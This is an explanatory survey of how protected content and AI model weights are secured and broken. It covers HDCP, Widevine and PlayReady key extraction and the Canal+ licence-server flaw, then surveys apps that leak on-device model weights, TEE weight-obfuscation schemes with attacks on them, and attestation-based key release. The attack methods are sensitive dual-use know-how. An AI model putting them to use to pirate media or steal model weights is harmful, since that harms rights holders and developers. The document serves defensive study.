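HDCP also had a revocation list. New discs and broadcasts could carry the public vectors of compromised devices, and a player would then refuse to send films to those devices. This works against an attacker who has copied one screen's keys, but an attacker with the master matrix can switch to another of the roughly 138 billion public vectors with 20 ones and 20 zeros. Crosby and colleagues described a simpler attack, in which a pirate screen repeats the public vector the player has just sent and computes the matching secret vector, so the player could block the screen only by putting itself on the list.

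In September 2010, an unknown person posted the master matrix online with instructions for using it. Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine and said it believed someone had worked it out from devices rather than stolen it. That explanation is plausible but unproven. Early in 2011, Robert Johnson, who had worked on the 2001 analysis, and two colleagues reported that they had recovered the matrix themselves from the keys of 41 monitors. The matrix takes up about 11 kilobytes, far more than an AACS processing key but less than a small photograph.

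Cablefax's *the high def security crack* explained to the television industry that the revocation list could no longer lock pirates out, because they could create a new key whenever Intel blocked an old one. Intel threatened to sue anyone who used the matrix to build unlicensed hardware.

The leak probably did not increase piracy much. People could already copy Blu-ray discs directly and get the compressed film exactly as the studio had encoded it. The film is uncompressed on the cable, and two hours of high-definition video take up about a terabyte, so a pirate has to compress it again and loses some quality. The leak mattered more for material that pirates could not yet decrypt at its source.

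Intel's licensing company published version 2 of HDCP in 2008, two years before the leak. Version 2 has little in common with the first version except the name and the revocation system. It uses standard public-key cryptography to agree on a key, so extracting keys from any number of screens does not reveal a master matrix. It also checks that the receiver is nearby by measuring how quickly it replies.

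In 2012, a researcher showed that the new version was also flawed. An attacker who had recorded two devices pairing under version 2.1 could repeat the exchange with a small change and recover the secret they shared. Version 2.2, released that October, fixed the flaw by having the receiver contribute a random number.

Millions of older televisions support only the first version, however, and their owners expect new players to work with them. In 2015, the Chinese company LegendSky began selling a box that accepted a version 2.2 signal and passed on the film under weaker protection or none. Warner Bros and the licensing company sued. LegendSky argued that the box only converted the encryption to an older version and did not remove it, and the parties settled in 2016. The distinction hardly matters to a pirate, who can use the published matrix to decrypt anything sent under the old version. Version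 2.2 lets studios mark a film so that devices will not send it to older screens, but a converter can ignore the mark.

### Which failures could be repaired

| | CSS (DVD) | AACS (early Blu-ray and HD DVD) | HDCP, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaked | One player key, then all of them | Title keys, a processing key, then device keys | The master matrix |
| How many devices an attacker had to break | One, and later none | One, and another after each revocation | About 40 |
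| What the leak covered | Every DVD, old or new | Every disc made before the next media key block | Every connection between version 1 devices |
| Possible repair | None without replacing all players | New discs only | New devices only |

Of the three systems, AACS shared the least between players and was the only one that could be repaired without new equipment. In CSS, each player key opened every disc, and the cipher was so weak that an attacker with one key could work out the others. HDCP gave every device a different set of keys, but the sets were related, and 40 of them were enough to compute a system-wide secret. Designers of such systems therefore have to consider what an attacker could compute from several different keys, as well as how many devices share each key.

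The subset-difference scheme in AACS resists coalitions of any size, so attackers cannot break it by combining keys from many devices, as they can with HDCP. In practice, the supply of badly protected players limited AACS. Each revocation took the licensing authority weeks or months, and attackers needed only one licensed program that kept its keys in ordinary computer memory.

### Ultra-HD discs

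Ultra-HD Blu-ray, released in 2016, uses a second generation of AACS and version 2.2 of HDCP. Its designers tried to protect the most vulnerable point, keys held in the ordinary memory of personal computers, by requiring licensed player software to use SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. Researchers later extracted ultra-HD disc keys from SGX. Intel has also dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, so people who buy a new computer may be unable to play the discs with licensed software.

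Full copies of ultra-HD discs began to circulate on pirate sites in 2017, about a year after the format's launch. The AACS authority has continued to issue media key blocks, whose version numbers had reached 78 by August 2022 and have since passed 80. Public lists give release dates for many of these versions but not when anyone first circumvented them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a revocation now protects new discs for longer than it did in 2008.

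## The record of streaming services

A disc has to carry everything a player needs, because many players never connect to a network. A streaming device is online when somebody starts a film, so the service can decide then whether to send it the content key. The main systems for doing this are Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay. Widevine is built into Android phones, many smart televisions, and browsers such as Chrome and Firefox. *Wideshears* (Zhao, 2021) cites Widevine's own figures from late 2020 of five billion devices and 82 billion licences every three months, or about 10,000 licences a second.

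### A key for each request

An online service can revoke devices in the simplest way, by giving each device its own copy of the content key. The licence server makes a copy only when a device requests one, and makes none for blacklisted devices. Revocation therefore protects old films as well as new ones, because the encrypted file contains only an identifying number for its content key. A revoked device can open only the films whose keys its owner has already extracted.

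Google does not publish Widevine's design. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, worked out its key hierarchy by taking apart the Android software:

```
device key      in the device from the factory
      |
      |  protects the delivery of
      v
RSA key pair    one per device, from a provisioning server
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
session key     new for each licence
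      |
      |  yields a key that decrypts
      v
content key     usually the same for every customer
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
film
```

The device key is part of a 128-byte record called the keybox, which also contains a device identifier. A phone normally uses the keybox once, to obtain a public and a private key for RSA encryption. Google can replace this pair over the internet, whereas the keybox is installed at the factory. Widevine's desktop browser module has its RSA key built into the program in disguised form.

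Streaming services rarely use a different content key for each user. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems*, a comparative study by Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis from Royal Holloway, University of London, cites earlier tests in which most streaming apps gave all users the same keys for a given film. It also cites a 2018 study that found one key protecting all 40 million songs in Amazon Music's collection.

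### One Widevine request

*Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard* (Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the exchange that begins when a subscriber opens a film in a laptop browser. EME is the web standard that lets a page pass messages to whichever DRM module the browser contains.

1. The browser downloads the encrypted film and gives the number of its content key to the Widevine module.
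2. The module writes a request containing that number, the time and a nonce, which is a random number for one use only. It adds the device's public key and a description of the device, encrypted so that only the licence server can read them. It signs the request with the device's private key.
3. The browser forwards the request. The server checks the signature and confirms that Widevine has certified the device. Checking that the customer has paid is a separate job for the streaming service.
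4. The server creates a session key and encrypts it under the device's public key. From the session key and the request it computes three more keys, one to encrypt the content key and two to detect tampering. It returns the encrypted content key with the nonce and the rules for using it, such as an expiry time.
5. The module decrypts the session key, computes the same three keys, and checks that the licence is unaltered and matches its request. It then deletes the nonce, so that the same licence will not load twice.
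6. The module decrypts the content key and starts decrypting the film.

The browser handles every message but never receives the content key in readable form. If the rules allow it, the module can later request a renewal, which changes the expiry time but not the content key.

### What the formal analysis proved

Delaune and colleagues modelled this protocol in Tamarin, a program that proves a security goal holds in every possible run of a model or finds a run that breaks it. Their attacker is a subscriber who controls the browser and can read, change or invent any message passing through it. They assumed that the module does not leak its secrets, the ciphers are unbreakable, the server follows the protocol and the device's clock is correct.

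| Goal | Existing protocol | With their repair |
|---|---|---|
| The content key stays secret | Proved | Proved |
| A device loads an initial licence only as the server issued it | Proved | Proved |
| An initial licence loads only once, and only on the device that requested it | Proved | Proved |
| The device enforces the initial expiry time | Proved | Proved |
| A device loads a renewal only as the server issued it | Fails | Proved |
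| A renewal loads only once, and only on the device that requested it | Proved | Proved |
| The device enforces the renewed expiry time | Fails | Proved |
| A device accepts a renewal only if the licence permits one | Fails | Proved |

The three failures have the same cause. Some versions of the module seem to compute keys from a new session key and store them before checking the rest of the licence. An attacker can send a false licence with a session key they chose. The module rejects the licence but keeps the keys, and the attacker can then forge a renewal that practically never expires. To prevent this, Delaune and colleagues proposed that the server sign each initial licence and that the module accept only one server's signature per session.

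For legal reasons, the researchers did not try the attack on a real service, and some versions of Widevine may not be vulnerable. They wrote to Widevine in March 2024 and had received no reply when they published.

The attack lets a subscriber keep watching after a licence should have expired, but it does not reveal the content key. The proof that the key stays secret covers the messages but not attacks on the module itself, which people have used to extract keys.

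Even within its scope, the proof applies to Widevine only if the model describes it accurately. In *Narrowbeer*, two of the same researchers, Roudot and Sabt (2025), later used one licence repeatedly on different desktop computers with real streaming services. The third goal in the table rules this out, so their attack must rely on behaviour that the model omitted or described wrongly. The researchers had warned in the earlier paper that Widevine might behave in ways they had been unable to trigger.

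### Software and hardware levels

Widevine and PlayReady both grade devices by how well they protect keys, and the licence server can take the grade into account.

| Protection | Widevine | PlayReady |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly disguised software | L3 | SL2000 |
| Keys in a trusted execution environment, decrypted video outside it | L2 | None |
| Keys and video processing in a trusted execution environment | L1 | SL3000 |

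PlayReady also has a testing level, SL150, which does not protect keys. Android devices use only Widevine's L1 and L3, and Widevine limits those at L3 to video below high definition, so a pirate who breaks an L3 device should get only a poor copy.

The limit works only if services apply it. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* reports that in 2024 the company extracted keys from software-level PlayReady on Windows and used them to decrypt films at 1080p (full high definition). None of the services the company tested required hardware protection on Windows, and if a user switched it off, the service continued with the software level.

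Services can also leave some material unencrypted. Patat and colleagues found that Netflix encrypted its video but not its soundtracks. Anyone with a soundtrack's web address could download it for about 12 hours, from any country and without an account. Netflix did not know this until the researchers reported it. Six other services they checked, including Disney+ and Hulu, encrypted both video and soundtracks.

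### Repeated breaks of the software level

The software level uses white-box cryptography to hide a key from the computer's owner. This technique mixes the key into the program's calculations so that it never appears in memory as a separate number.

Neodyme's *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3* recounts how this failed. In 2019, the researcher David Buchanan recovered the key that protected the keybox in Chrome's version. He used differential fault analysis, causing small errors in a calculation and working out the key from the differences between right and wrong results. A year later, Tomer Hadad broke an updated version that used RSA, and released a browser extension that could decrypt content. Google had copies removed from the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2020.

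Patat and colleagues then recovered the root secret of the software level on Android without undoing its obfuscation. They first studied the hardware version of the same program, which was not obfuscated and even contained plain-language error messages. This showed them what the program had to do at each step, and therefore when its secret would be in memory. They reported the flaw to Google and handed over the extracted keys so that the companies concerned could revoke them.

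In 2025, Neodyme repeated the 2019 type of attack on an Android version of the Widevine library, running it in a simulated environment on an ordinary computer. The library dated from April 2018, so the result is not evidence about current versions, but old versions matter as long as services accept them. In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022) tested how premium streaming apps treated old phones and recovered films or programmes from many of them, including Netflix. Blocking old phones would also shut out the customers who still use them.

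The tools have kept returning despite takedown notices. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* traces them from the 2020 browser extension, through another program in 2021 and 2022, to a project that the owner of OnlyFans asked GitHub to remove in April 2025. GitHub received 645 complaints about all kinds of circumvention tools in 2025, up from 63 in 2020, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

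### A break of the hardware level

Zhao broke the stronger level, L1, in 2021 on phones with Qualcomm's trusted execution environment. Zhao called this environment a very difficult target, partly because it often returned only an error code. According to Rafi and colleagues, Zhao defeated its random placement of programs in memory and recovered the Widevine keybox from its protected storage.

A keybox belongs to one device, so Google can revoke it without affecting other phones. The method for extracting a keybox is more serious than the loss of a single one because it might work on every phone with the same flaw, which would make it a class break.

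Rafi and colleagues nevertheless rated the risk from weaknesses in trusted execution environments as low, because attacks require specialist equipment and skills. Attacks do require skill, but Zhao's was on software, so the point about equipment doesn't apply to it. The need for skill also offers little protection when one expert can supply content keys to everyone else.

The Royal Holloway study compared Widevine, FairPlay and PlayReady on 21 security properties, using public documents instead of experiments. Its main concern was the unsigned lists that players use to find and download each part of a film. An attacker who replaced such a list could direct a viewer's device to malicious files, which endangers the viewer more than the studio. The study's most useful finding for key distribution is that none of the three systems checks who the user is. The streaming service has to build that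 check itself, and a Polish case showed what can happen when it does not.

### The Canal+ case

In 2022, Security Explorations, which had earlier broken the STMicroelectronics decoder chips, examined how Canal+ used PlayReady in Poland. The service offered more than 18,000 films to owners of its satellite receivers. The researchers had secrets from one of these receivers and wrote a program that imitated it. The licence server gave the program content keys without checking that the request came from a subscriber entitled to the films. The server that held the encrypted films didn't check this either.

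The company gave Microsoft its material in July and August 2022. Microsoft's security centre closed the case because nobody had broken into a server. In October, the PlayReady team took up the case and agreed that the receivers' group certificate, a single signed statement that a set of devices is genuine, should count as compromised.

Microsoft decided to wait until the receivers' manufacturer had fixed the problem before revoking the certificate, since it saw no sign of large-scale piracy and no strong pressure from film owners. Revoking it before the fix would presumably have stopped honest customers with those receivers from watching the films too.

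This is the same calculation as in the blacklisting game for Blu-ray, where revocation makes sense only if it saves more than it costs. But Microsoft had little basis for estimating the piracy. Security Explorations pointed out that the weakness had been open for more than four years and that the films carried no marks for tracing copies. If someone had secretly copied the library, nobody could have traced the copies to these receivers.

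Microsoft also said that authentication was the operator's job and that it could not supervise several hundred companies that used its server software. In an e-mail that Security Explorations published, Microsoft wrote that if such companies fail to authenticate clients correctly, "a client-side secret theft is game over". It recommended its own complete service, Azure Media Services, which included authentication. In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would close the service the following year.

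Canal+ began withdrawing its film service from some receiver models in 2023, reportedly as part of work to improve content security. According to press reports that October, three models had already lost the service, a fourth would lose it in November, and three more would follow later. Customers with those models had to replace them or do without the films. Security Explorations infers that Canal+ was responding to its findings, which is likely, although Canal+ had never asked to see the research. In July 2024, the researchers could still obtain keys with an invented receiver identity.

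Microsoft revoked the certificate on 12 August 2024, two years after the first report. Security Explorations had its program working again in less than an hour. It replaced the receiver's identity with one extracted from a Windows computer, and the Canal+ server accepted it because the certificates of both devices trace back to the same root key. Microsoft's activation service also issued new identities, apparently without limit, to computers that did not exist.

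The researchers concluded that revocation is "rather irrelevant" when hundreds of millions of Windows identities are available. That is true if a server accepts all of them, but an operator whose customers use only its own receivers could in principle refuse Windows identities, and could link each request to a paying subscriber.

Nearly all of this, including the tests and the e-mails from Microsoft, comes from Security Explorations' own account. The company wanted to sell its later research to Microsoft, so it had a commercial interest in the findings looking serious. It offered a mathematical check for the Windows research. A PlayReady licence ends with a signature, and the company reproduced that signature using a key delivered in the same encrypted package as the content key. It reported doing this for Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max, Canal+ Online and SkyShowtime. When SecurityWeek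 asked the affected services, only Amazon replied. Amazon did not confirm that the published key was genuine, but said it had referred the matter to Microsoft and had no evidence that anyone had used the technique against Prime Video.

### The 2025 leak of hardware-level certificates

In the summer of 2025, a GitHub account named Widevineleak published PlayReady certificates from both SL2000 and SL3000, the hardware-based security level that protects ultra-high-definition films. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reported that Microsoft had the SL3000 list and two copies removed. Microsoft's notice described the files as part of its product and said they allowed people to pirate protected content, which is good evidence that at least some of the certificates were genuine. TorrentFreak did not report where the account got them, so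 it is unclear whether someone broke the hardware or the certificates leaked from a manufacturer.

The SL2000 list was still online when TorrentFreak wrote about it and wondered what this meant for Microsoft's strategy. Microsoft had not given up on the SL2000 level entirely, since it had asked GitHub the previous December to remove two collections of SL2000 material (Microsoft, 2024).

A takedown removes a file from one website, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Amazon's suspension of accounts was a more useful response, because anyone using a leaked certificate still needs an account to request licences. TorrentFreak saw an e-mail in which Amazon indefinitely suspended a Prime Video account for breaking its terms of use, which forbid bypassing DRM. The site linked the suspensions to the leaked certificates and reported similar bans for users of another tool. Amazon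 did not comment, so the number of suspended accounts is not public.

### What the licence server can control

Every key request identifies the account and device, and the service can act on this immediately. It can limit the number of licences per account. If the limit were 20 a day, one dishonest subscriber would need 900 days to collect the keys to a library of 18,000 films, and 30 subscribers would need a month. The service can also limit how many devices play at once. With FairPlay, it can give each device a temporary slot, and playback stops if the device does not renew it.

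A service can also refuse one device model, or send it only low-resolution films, while other services continue to accept it. This is less drastic than revoking a certificate everywhere, but honest owners of the model still lose access or picture quality on that service.

These controls depend on recognizing a suspicious request. A service can easily recognize a published certificate because it can download the same list as the pirates, but a certificate that one group keeps to itself is much harder to spot. In 2026, Streaming Media's *License-Layer Security* described pirates combining extracted device certificates with valid accounts, so that each request looks legitimate to the DRM server. Patat and colleagues objected that the device identifiers that make blocking possible also let companies track what people watch without their consent.

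More operators will soon have to make these decisions. Streaming Media's *View From the Top*, a 2026 article by a company that sells an alternative, reports that Google will close its free Widevine licence service in April 2027. Its users will have to run their own licence servers or hire someone else to run them. The change could give operators more control over who receives keys, or it could lead to more servers without the checks Canal+ omitted.

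Once a content key is out, none of these controls can stop people from using it. The expiry time in a licence is an instruction to the DRM module, and a pirate program can ignore it. The key does not necessarily change when the licence expires. Security Explorations found that licences for Canal+ live channels expired after eight hours, but the channels had the same content keys on 11 May 2024 as on 24 April. A satellite channel that changed its control word every ten seconds would have used about 147,000 control words in those 17 days. Pirates would have had to send out every one, whereas a single message would have been enough for the Canal+ keys.

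A service can re-encrypt a film with a new key, but anyone who saved the old file can still open it with the old key. Limits on accounts do little to protect a popular new release, because a pirate needs only one licence, which any subscriber can request on the first evening.

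## Surveys of AI models shipped inside apps and devices

A phone app with a built-in AI model gives every user the same weights, much as a streaming service sends everyone the same film. Anyone can download and unpack an app, so researchers have been able to count how many developers protect their models. Many do not even encrypt the model file.

### The first large count

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. The study's program unpacked each app, searched its code for terms that machine-learning libraries use, and looked for files that could be models. To detect encryption, it measured each file's entropy, a score from 0 to 8 for how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values. Encrypted models scored almost exactly 8, while unencrypted ones typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

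The program found models in 1,468 apps, and the developers of 602 (41 percent) had not encrypted them. The unencrypted share was 74 percent on Google Play and 34 percent in the larger Chinese store, where many apps used face-recognition software from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime.

The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models by running apps on their own phones and copying the decrypted weights from memory.

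| Stage | Apps |
|---|---|
| Apps with encrypted models | 866 |
| Apps chosen for testing | 82 |
| Apps in which the researchers got the model to run | 29 |
| Apps from which they recovered a model | 18 |

The researchers succeeded in 62 percent of the apps whose models ran (the paper gives 66). This rate can't be generalized to all encrypted models, because many of the apps were chosen for their popular models. The 53 apps in which no model ran aren't evidence of good protection, because some required a local phone number or bank account, which the researchers lacked but an ordinary customer would have.

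A second layer of encryption did not protect one developer's models. The developer had encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The app had to remove both layers before it could use the models, and Sun and colleagues found the decrypted models in memory.

App developers often buy models from the same supplier, so the 18 successful attempts exposed models used in 347 apps. One SenseTime model, which checks that the camera is seeing a live person, appeared in 81 apps. Rambus argued that the weakest television receiver determines an operator's risk. The same is true of a shared model, since a thief can take it from whichever app protects it worst.

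Some suppliers' software checks for a paid licence before it decrypts the model. But developers left the licence file unprotected inside the app, where anyone could copy it. The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one that 12 companies shared. They suspected illegal copying. There was a clear motive, because one supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

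The researchers also contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another was waiting for hardware that could protect them.

### Later counts

In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same scanning program on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could extract 49 percent of all the models, and 34 percent of the distinct ones, directly from the packages. The share they could extract rose over the four years they covered. The earlier study's figure, counted by model instead of by app, was 65 percent unprotected, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

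Recovering encrypted models from memory was much less successful than before. The older tool could recognize only two file formats, which just 27 distinct encrypted models used. The researchers tried ten of these and did not recover any complete models. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required a phone number or a bank account. Nayan and colleagues concluded that such attacks are hard to carry out on a large scale. This difficulty gives app developers as a group some protection, but a thief who wants one particular model can spend weeks on it.

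A Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds, so decryption time is unlikely to explain why developers leave models unencrypted. Nayan and colleagues suggested that the available tools are too specialized. Most of them work with only one company's products, and the few research tools focus on TensorFlow, a Google framework that accounted for about 7 percent of the models in their collection.

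*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 papers on attacks and defences. None of the attack papers is later than 2024, so the review adds no newer count. It describes DeMistify, a 2024 tool that could reuse models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 percent). DeMistify finds the parts of an app needed to run the model and writes a script that calls them, which helps it get around licence checks. This probably explains much of the difference from Nayan's ten failures. But running a model through an app's own code is less useful to a thief than copying the weights, which the thief could then retrain or sell.

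Another survey, by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, calls model theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and file formats. These measures can delay an attacker, as secret designs can in pay television. Huang and colleagues also consider attacks on running models practical when attackers use their own devices, as any customer can.

### Memory that the owner can read

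These models leak because the app leaves their decrypted weights in ordinary memory, as WinDVD did with the keys of HD DVDs. The operating system stops one app from reading another's memory, but it cannot stop a device's owner who has taken control of the system. A film passes through memory a little at a time, whereas an app usually keeps all of a model's weights there while using the model.

The main processor and AI accelerator in phones and embedded boards usually share memory chips, which creates another weakness. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) demonstrated this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a commercial NVIDIA board. Naskar loaded two small image models and a small language model, then used administrator rights to find and read their weights in the shared memory. The copies matched the originals byte for byte, and the attack did not need a software flaw.

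Naskar had loaded the models unencrypted, so the experiment did not defeat any protection. But an app that decrypts its model into the same memory would leave the model equally exposed.

Tessera, the design that Naskar proposes, keeps the decrypted weights out of shared memory:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own RSA key pair and stores the private key in the chip, where only a secure area can use it.
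2. The developer encrypts the weights under a random key for that model. The developer then encrypts the model key under the chip's public key, together with a code that identifies the permitted app.
3. The secure area decrypts the model key, checks the app and passes the key to a decryption circuit between the memory and the accelerator.
4. The circuit decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as they enter the accelerator's internal memory, which the main processor cannot read.

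The circuit combines each encrypted block with a keystream, a string of random-looking bits that it computes from the model key and the block's address. Using one keystream S for every block would be unsafe. If A and B are two blocks of weights and ⊕ stands for adding bits without carrying, then

(A ⊕ S) ⊕ (B ⊕ S) = A ⊕ B.

An attacker could therefore cancel S by combining two encrypted blocks. If B were all zeros, as blocks in some models are, the result would be A.

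The circuit can compute the keystream while the memory delivers the data. On the Xavier board, a software version took 16.8 nanoseconds, and a memory access took 43.2. Naskar projects that Tessera would reduce memory bandwidth by only 1.6 percent. The projection is a best case from a simplified calculation, since nobody has built the chip.

Tessera would stop the attack on the Jetson board. But as with the pairing keys in television receivers, a key stolen from one chip could expose the model everywhere, because the model key is the same for all customers. Naskar leaves out attacks that open the chip or cause faults in it, both of which attackers used on smart cards.

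### Disguised weights outside the TEE

Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE), but it has little memory and usually cannot use the graphics processor (GPU) efficiently. Sun and colleagues found that 54 percent of the apps with models used the GPU. Researchers have therefore proposed keeping a small secret in the TEE and having the GPU compute with disguised weights.

For example, suppose one layer of a model has two columns of weights, (1, 5) and (4, 2), and receives the input (2, 3). The correct outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14.

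1. The TEE swaps the columns, then multiplies the new first column by 10 and the new second column by 3. It gives the GPU the columns (40, 20) and (3, 15).
2. The GPU computes 2 × 40 + 3 × 20 = 140 and 2 × 3 + 3 × 15 = 51.
3. The TEE divides these by 10 and 3 to get 14 and 17, and swaps them back.

The GPU has multiplied by the weights without seeing the original columns. In a real layer with thousands of columns, the TEE does a very small share of the work.

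Many such schemes send data back to the TEE at every layer. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by also disguising the steps between layers, so the TEE handles only the first input and the final output. It multiplies each weight matrix by random matrices on both sides, which mixes rows as well as columns. Models protected this way took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer as unprotected ones, but were 8 to 9 times faster than models running entirely inside the TEE.

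*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes a scheme for convolutional networks, which are mostly used to recognize images. These networks apply small grids of weights, called kernels, to each part of a picture. The scheme subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels from each real kernel, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The GPU applies all the resulting kernels to the picture, and the TEE uses the secret proportions of each mixture to combine the results correctly.

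According to the abstract, this reduces the overhead by 16 percent compared with similar schemes, but the number is unreliable because a leftover drafting note beside it marks it for replacement with the actual value. The disguise may also be weak. Zheng and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer, so subtracting one disguised kernel from another gives the true difference between the originals, apart from the shuffling. An attacker might be able to match those differences with a similar public model.

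Both designs assume that nobody can read the TEE's memory, and Zheng and colleagues call the TEE "perfectly secure". Amulet decrypts the original weights inside the TEE before disguising them, so an attacker who broke in at that moment could copy them. In 2021, Zhao extracted Widevine secrets from a phone's TEE, which shows that the assumption can fail.

### Copying a model without breaking the TEE

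An attacker may not have to break into the TEE. In the small example, the disguised column (40, 20) is ten times as large as the original (4, 2), but its first number is still twice its second. Developers often start from a public model and adjust its weights for a particular task. If the public model has the columns (1.1, 4.9) and (3.9, 2.1), an attacker can easily match (40, 20) to (3.9, 2.1), whose first number is also about twice its second.

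In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this weakness into a general attack. They collected several disguised versions of the same weights, which are available because the TEE regularly changes the disguise. They removed much of the disguise by comparing these versions with each other and with the public model. They then corrected the remaining errors by training on the protected model's answers, using less than 1 percent as much data as its developer had.

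The attack produced close imitations of the protected models, with similar accuracy on their tasks. It worked against three recent schemes, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. The attack depends on a public model with similar weights, so a developer who trained a model from scratch and never released a related one would not be exposed to it.

Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. On average, it reduced the imitation's accuracy to about what an attacker could get by asking the model questions. However, they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new disguise. Amulet's two-sided mixing should help similarly, and Mao and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that their disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. This is stronger evidence than the lists of failed attacks that were all many earlier schemes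 offered, but the proof does not cover a broken TEE.

### Why server halls are different

There is strong evidence that encrypting the model file does not stop a capable owner of a phone or embedded board from copying the weights. The evidence is much weaker for models in a customer's server hall. Large servers usually have GPUs with their own memory, so the attack on the Jetson board would not work there unchanged. Some of these GPUs can also protect a whole model while it runs, which removes the need for disguised weights. Mao and colleagues note that such hardware exists mainly for cloud data centres, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their attack. Researchers have also attacked server TEEs, but by other methods.

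The models that Sun and colleagues listed as recovered ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes. A 140-gigabyte model is 7,000 times as large as the biggest of these, so someone watching the network has a better chance of noticing a copy leaving.

App stores also give researchers thousands of products to test, while a model that a developer delivers to a bank under contract never appears in an app store. The bank's guards and cameras may keep strangers away from the machines, but the bank controls that security, so it offers the developer little protection if the bank itself wants to copy the weights.

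## Published designs for releasing model keys to customers' servers

When a bank runs a developer's model on its own servers, the bank's administrators control the operating system, disks, network and server room. The hardware can still protect the model, because a server's main processor and GPU can both run in a mode that keeps the whole model inside a TEE while it answers requests. Most phones lack this protection, which the industry calls confidential computing. The bank receives the model as an encrypted file, and the key goes only to a machine that passes remote attestation.

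The GPU maker NVIDIA describes such a deployment in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture last updated in June 2026. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out design principles for the same task. "Inference" in the title means running a trained model.

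### One deployment, step by step

In this example, a developer licenses a 140-gigabyte model to a bank. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. NVIDIA specifies only a secure channel for delivering the key, so steps 3 and 6 use a temporary key pair, as described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The developer encrypts the weights under a random model key. It also builds a virtual machine image, a file that contains an operating system and the program that will run the model. It computes the image's measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the image. The developer then gives the model key to a key broker, along with a policy that lists the measurements, firmware and hardware it accepts.
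2. The bank copies the encrypted weights and the image to its server and starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory and measures the software it loads.
3. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and asks for the model key. A verifier, which checks evidence on the broker's behalf, replies with a fresh nonce.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key. The GPU signs a second report on its firmware and on whether its confidential mode is on. The signatures depend on secrets that the manufacturers put into the chips. NVIDIA states that it fuses the GPU's signing key into the silicon and that software can never read it.
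5. The verifier checks that certificates connect both signatures to the manufacturers and that nobody has revoked those certificates. It also checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent, and that the measurements match the policy.
6. The broker encrypts the model key under the temporary public key and sends it to the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the model key, and then the weights, in its protected memory. It sends the weights over an encrypted link to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.
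8. The model starts answering the bank's requests.

Several companies can share the fifth step. In Fortanix's product, services run by AMD, Intel or Microsoft help verify the processor's report, and NVIDIA's service verifies the GPU's. Fortanix then issues one certificate covering both.

The nonce stops the bank from resending reports recorded during an unmodified machine's startup to obtain the key for a modified machine. It would not stop a relay, in which an administrator runs the approved virtual machine on one server and a modified one on another. The modified machine could request the key, forward the nonce to the approved machine and return that machine's reports to the verifier. But those reports contain the approved machine's public key, so the modified machine would receive a message it cannot decrypt.

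In this design, the weights are readable in both the virtual machine and the GPU, so a flaw in either could expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an accelerator that would itself obtain the key. The main processor would then only pass along encrypted data, and the developer would have to rely on one protected environment instead of two.

### A device key that signs but does not decrypt

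The key hierarchy looks like this:

```
attestation keys      in the processor and the GPU
      |
      |  sign a report that contains
      v
session public key    new each time the virtual machine starts
      |
      |  used by the broker to encrypt
      v
model key             one per encrypted model file
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
weights               the same for every customer of that model
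```

It differs from the generic hierarchy mainly at the second level.

| Generic level | Equivalent here | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide secret | The manufacturers' root signing keys, and the broker's master key if it has one | A root signing key decrypts nothing, but its holder could certify a false device; a master key opens every model key stored under it |
| Device key | Attestation keys | They only sign, so the session key pair does the decrypting |
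| Content key | Model key | Each customer can have a different one |
| Content | Weights | None |

With envelope encryption, the model key is stored beside the weights, encrypted under a master key that never leaves the broker. The virtual machine sends the encrypted model key to the broker, which decrypts it and re-encrypts it for that session.

A thief with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report containing their own public key, and researchers have extracted such keys in laboratories. The thief must still ask the broker for the model key, much as a pirate with a stolen Widevine identity must ask a licence server, and the broker can log or refuse the request. Unlike a decoder's device key, a stolen attestation key does not decrypt the broker's earlier replies, because those depend on session keys that existed only inside the virtual machine.

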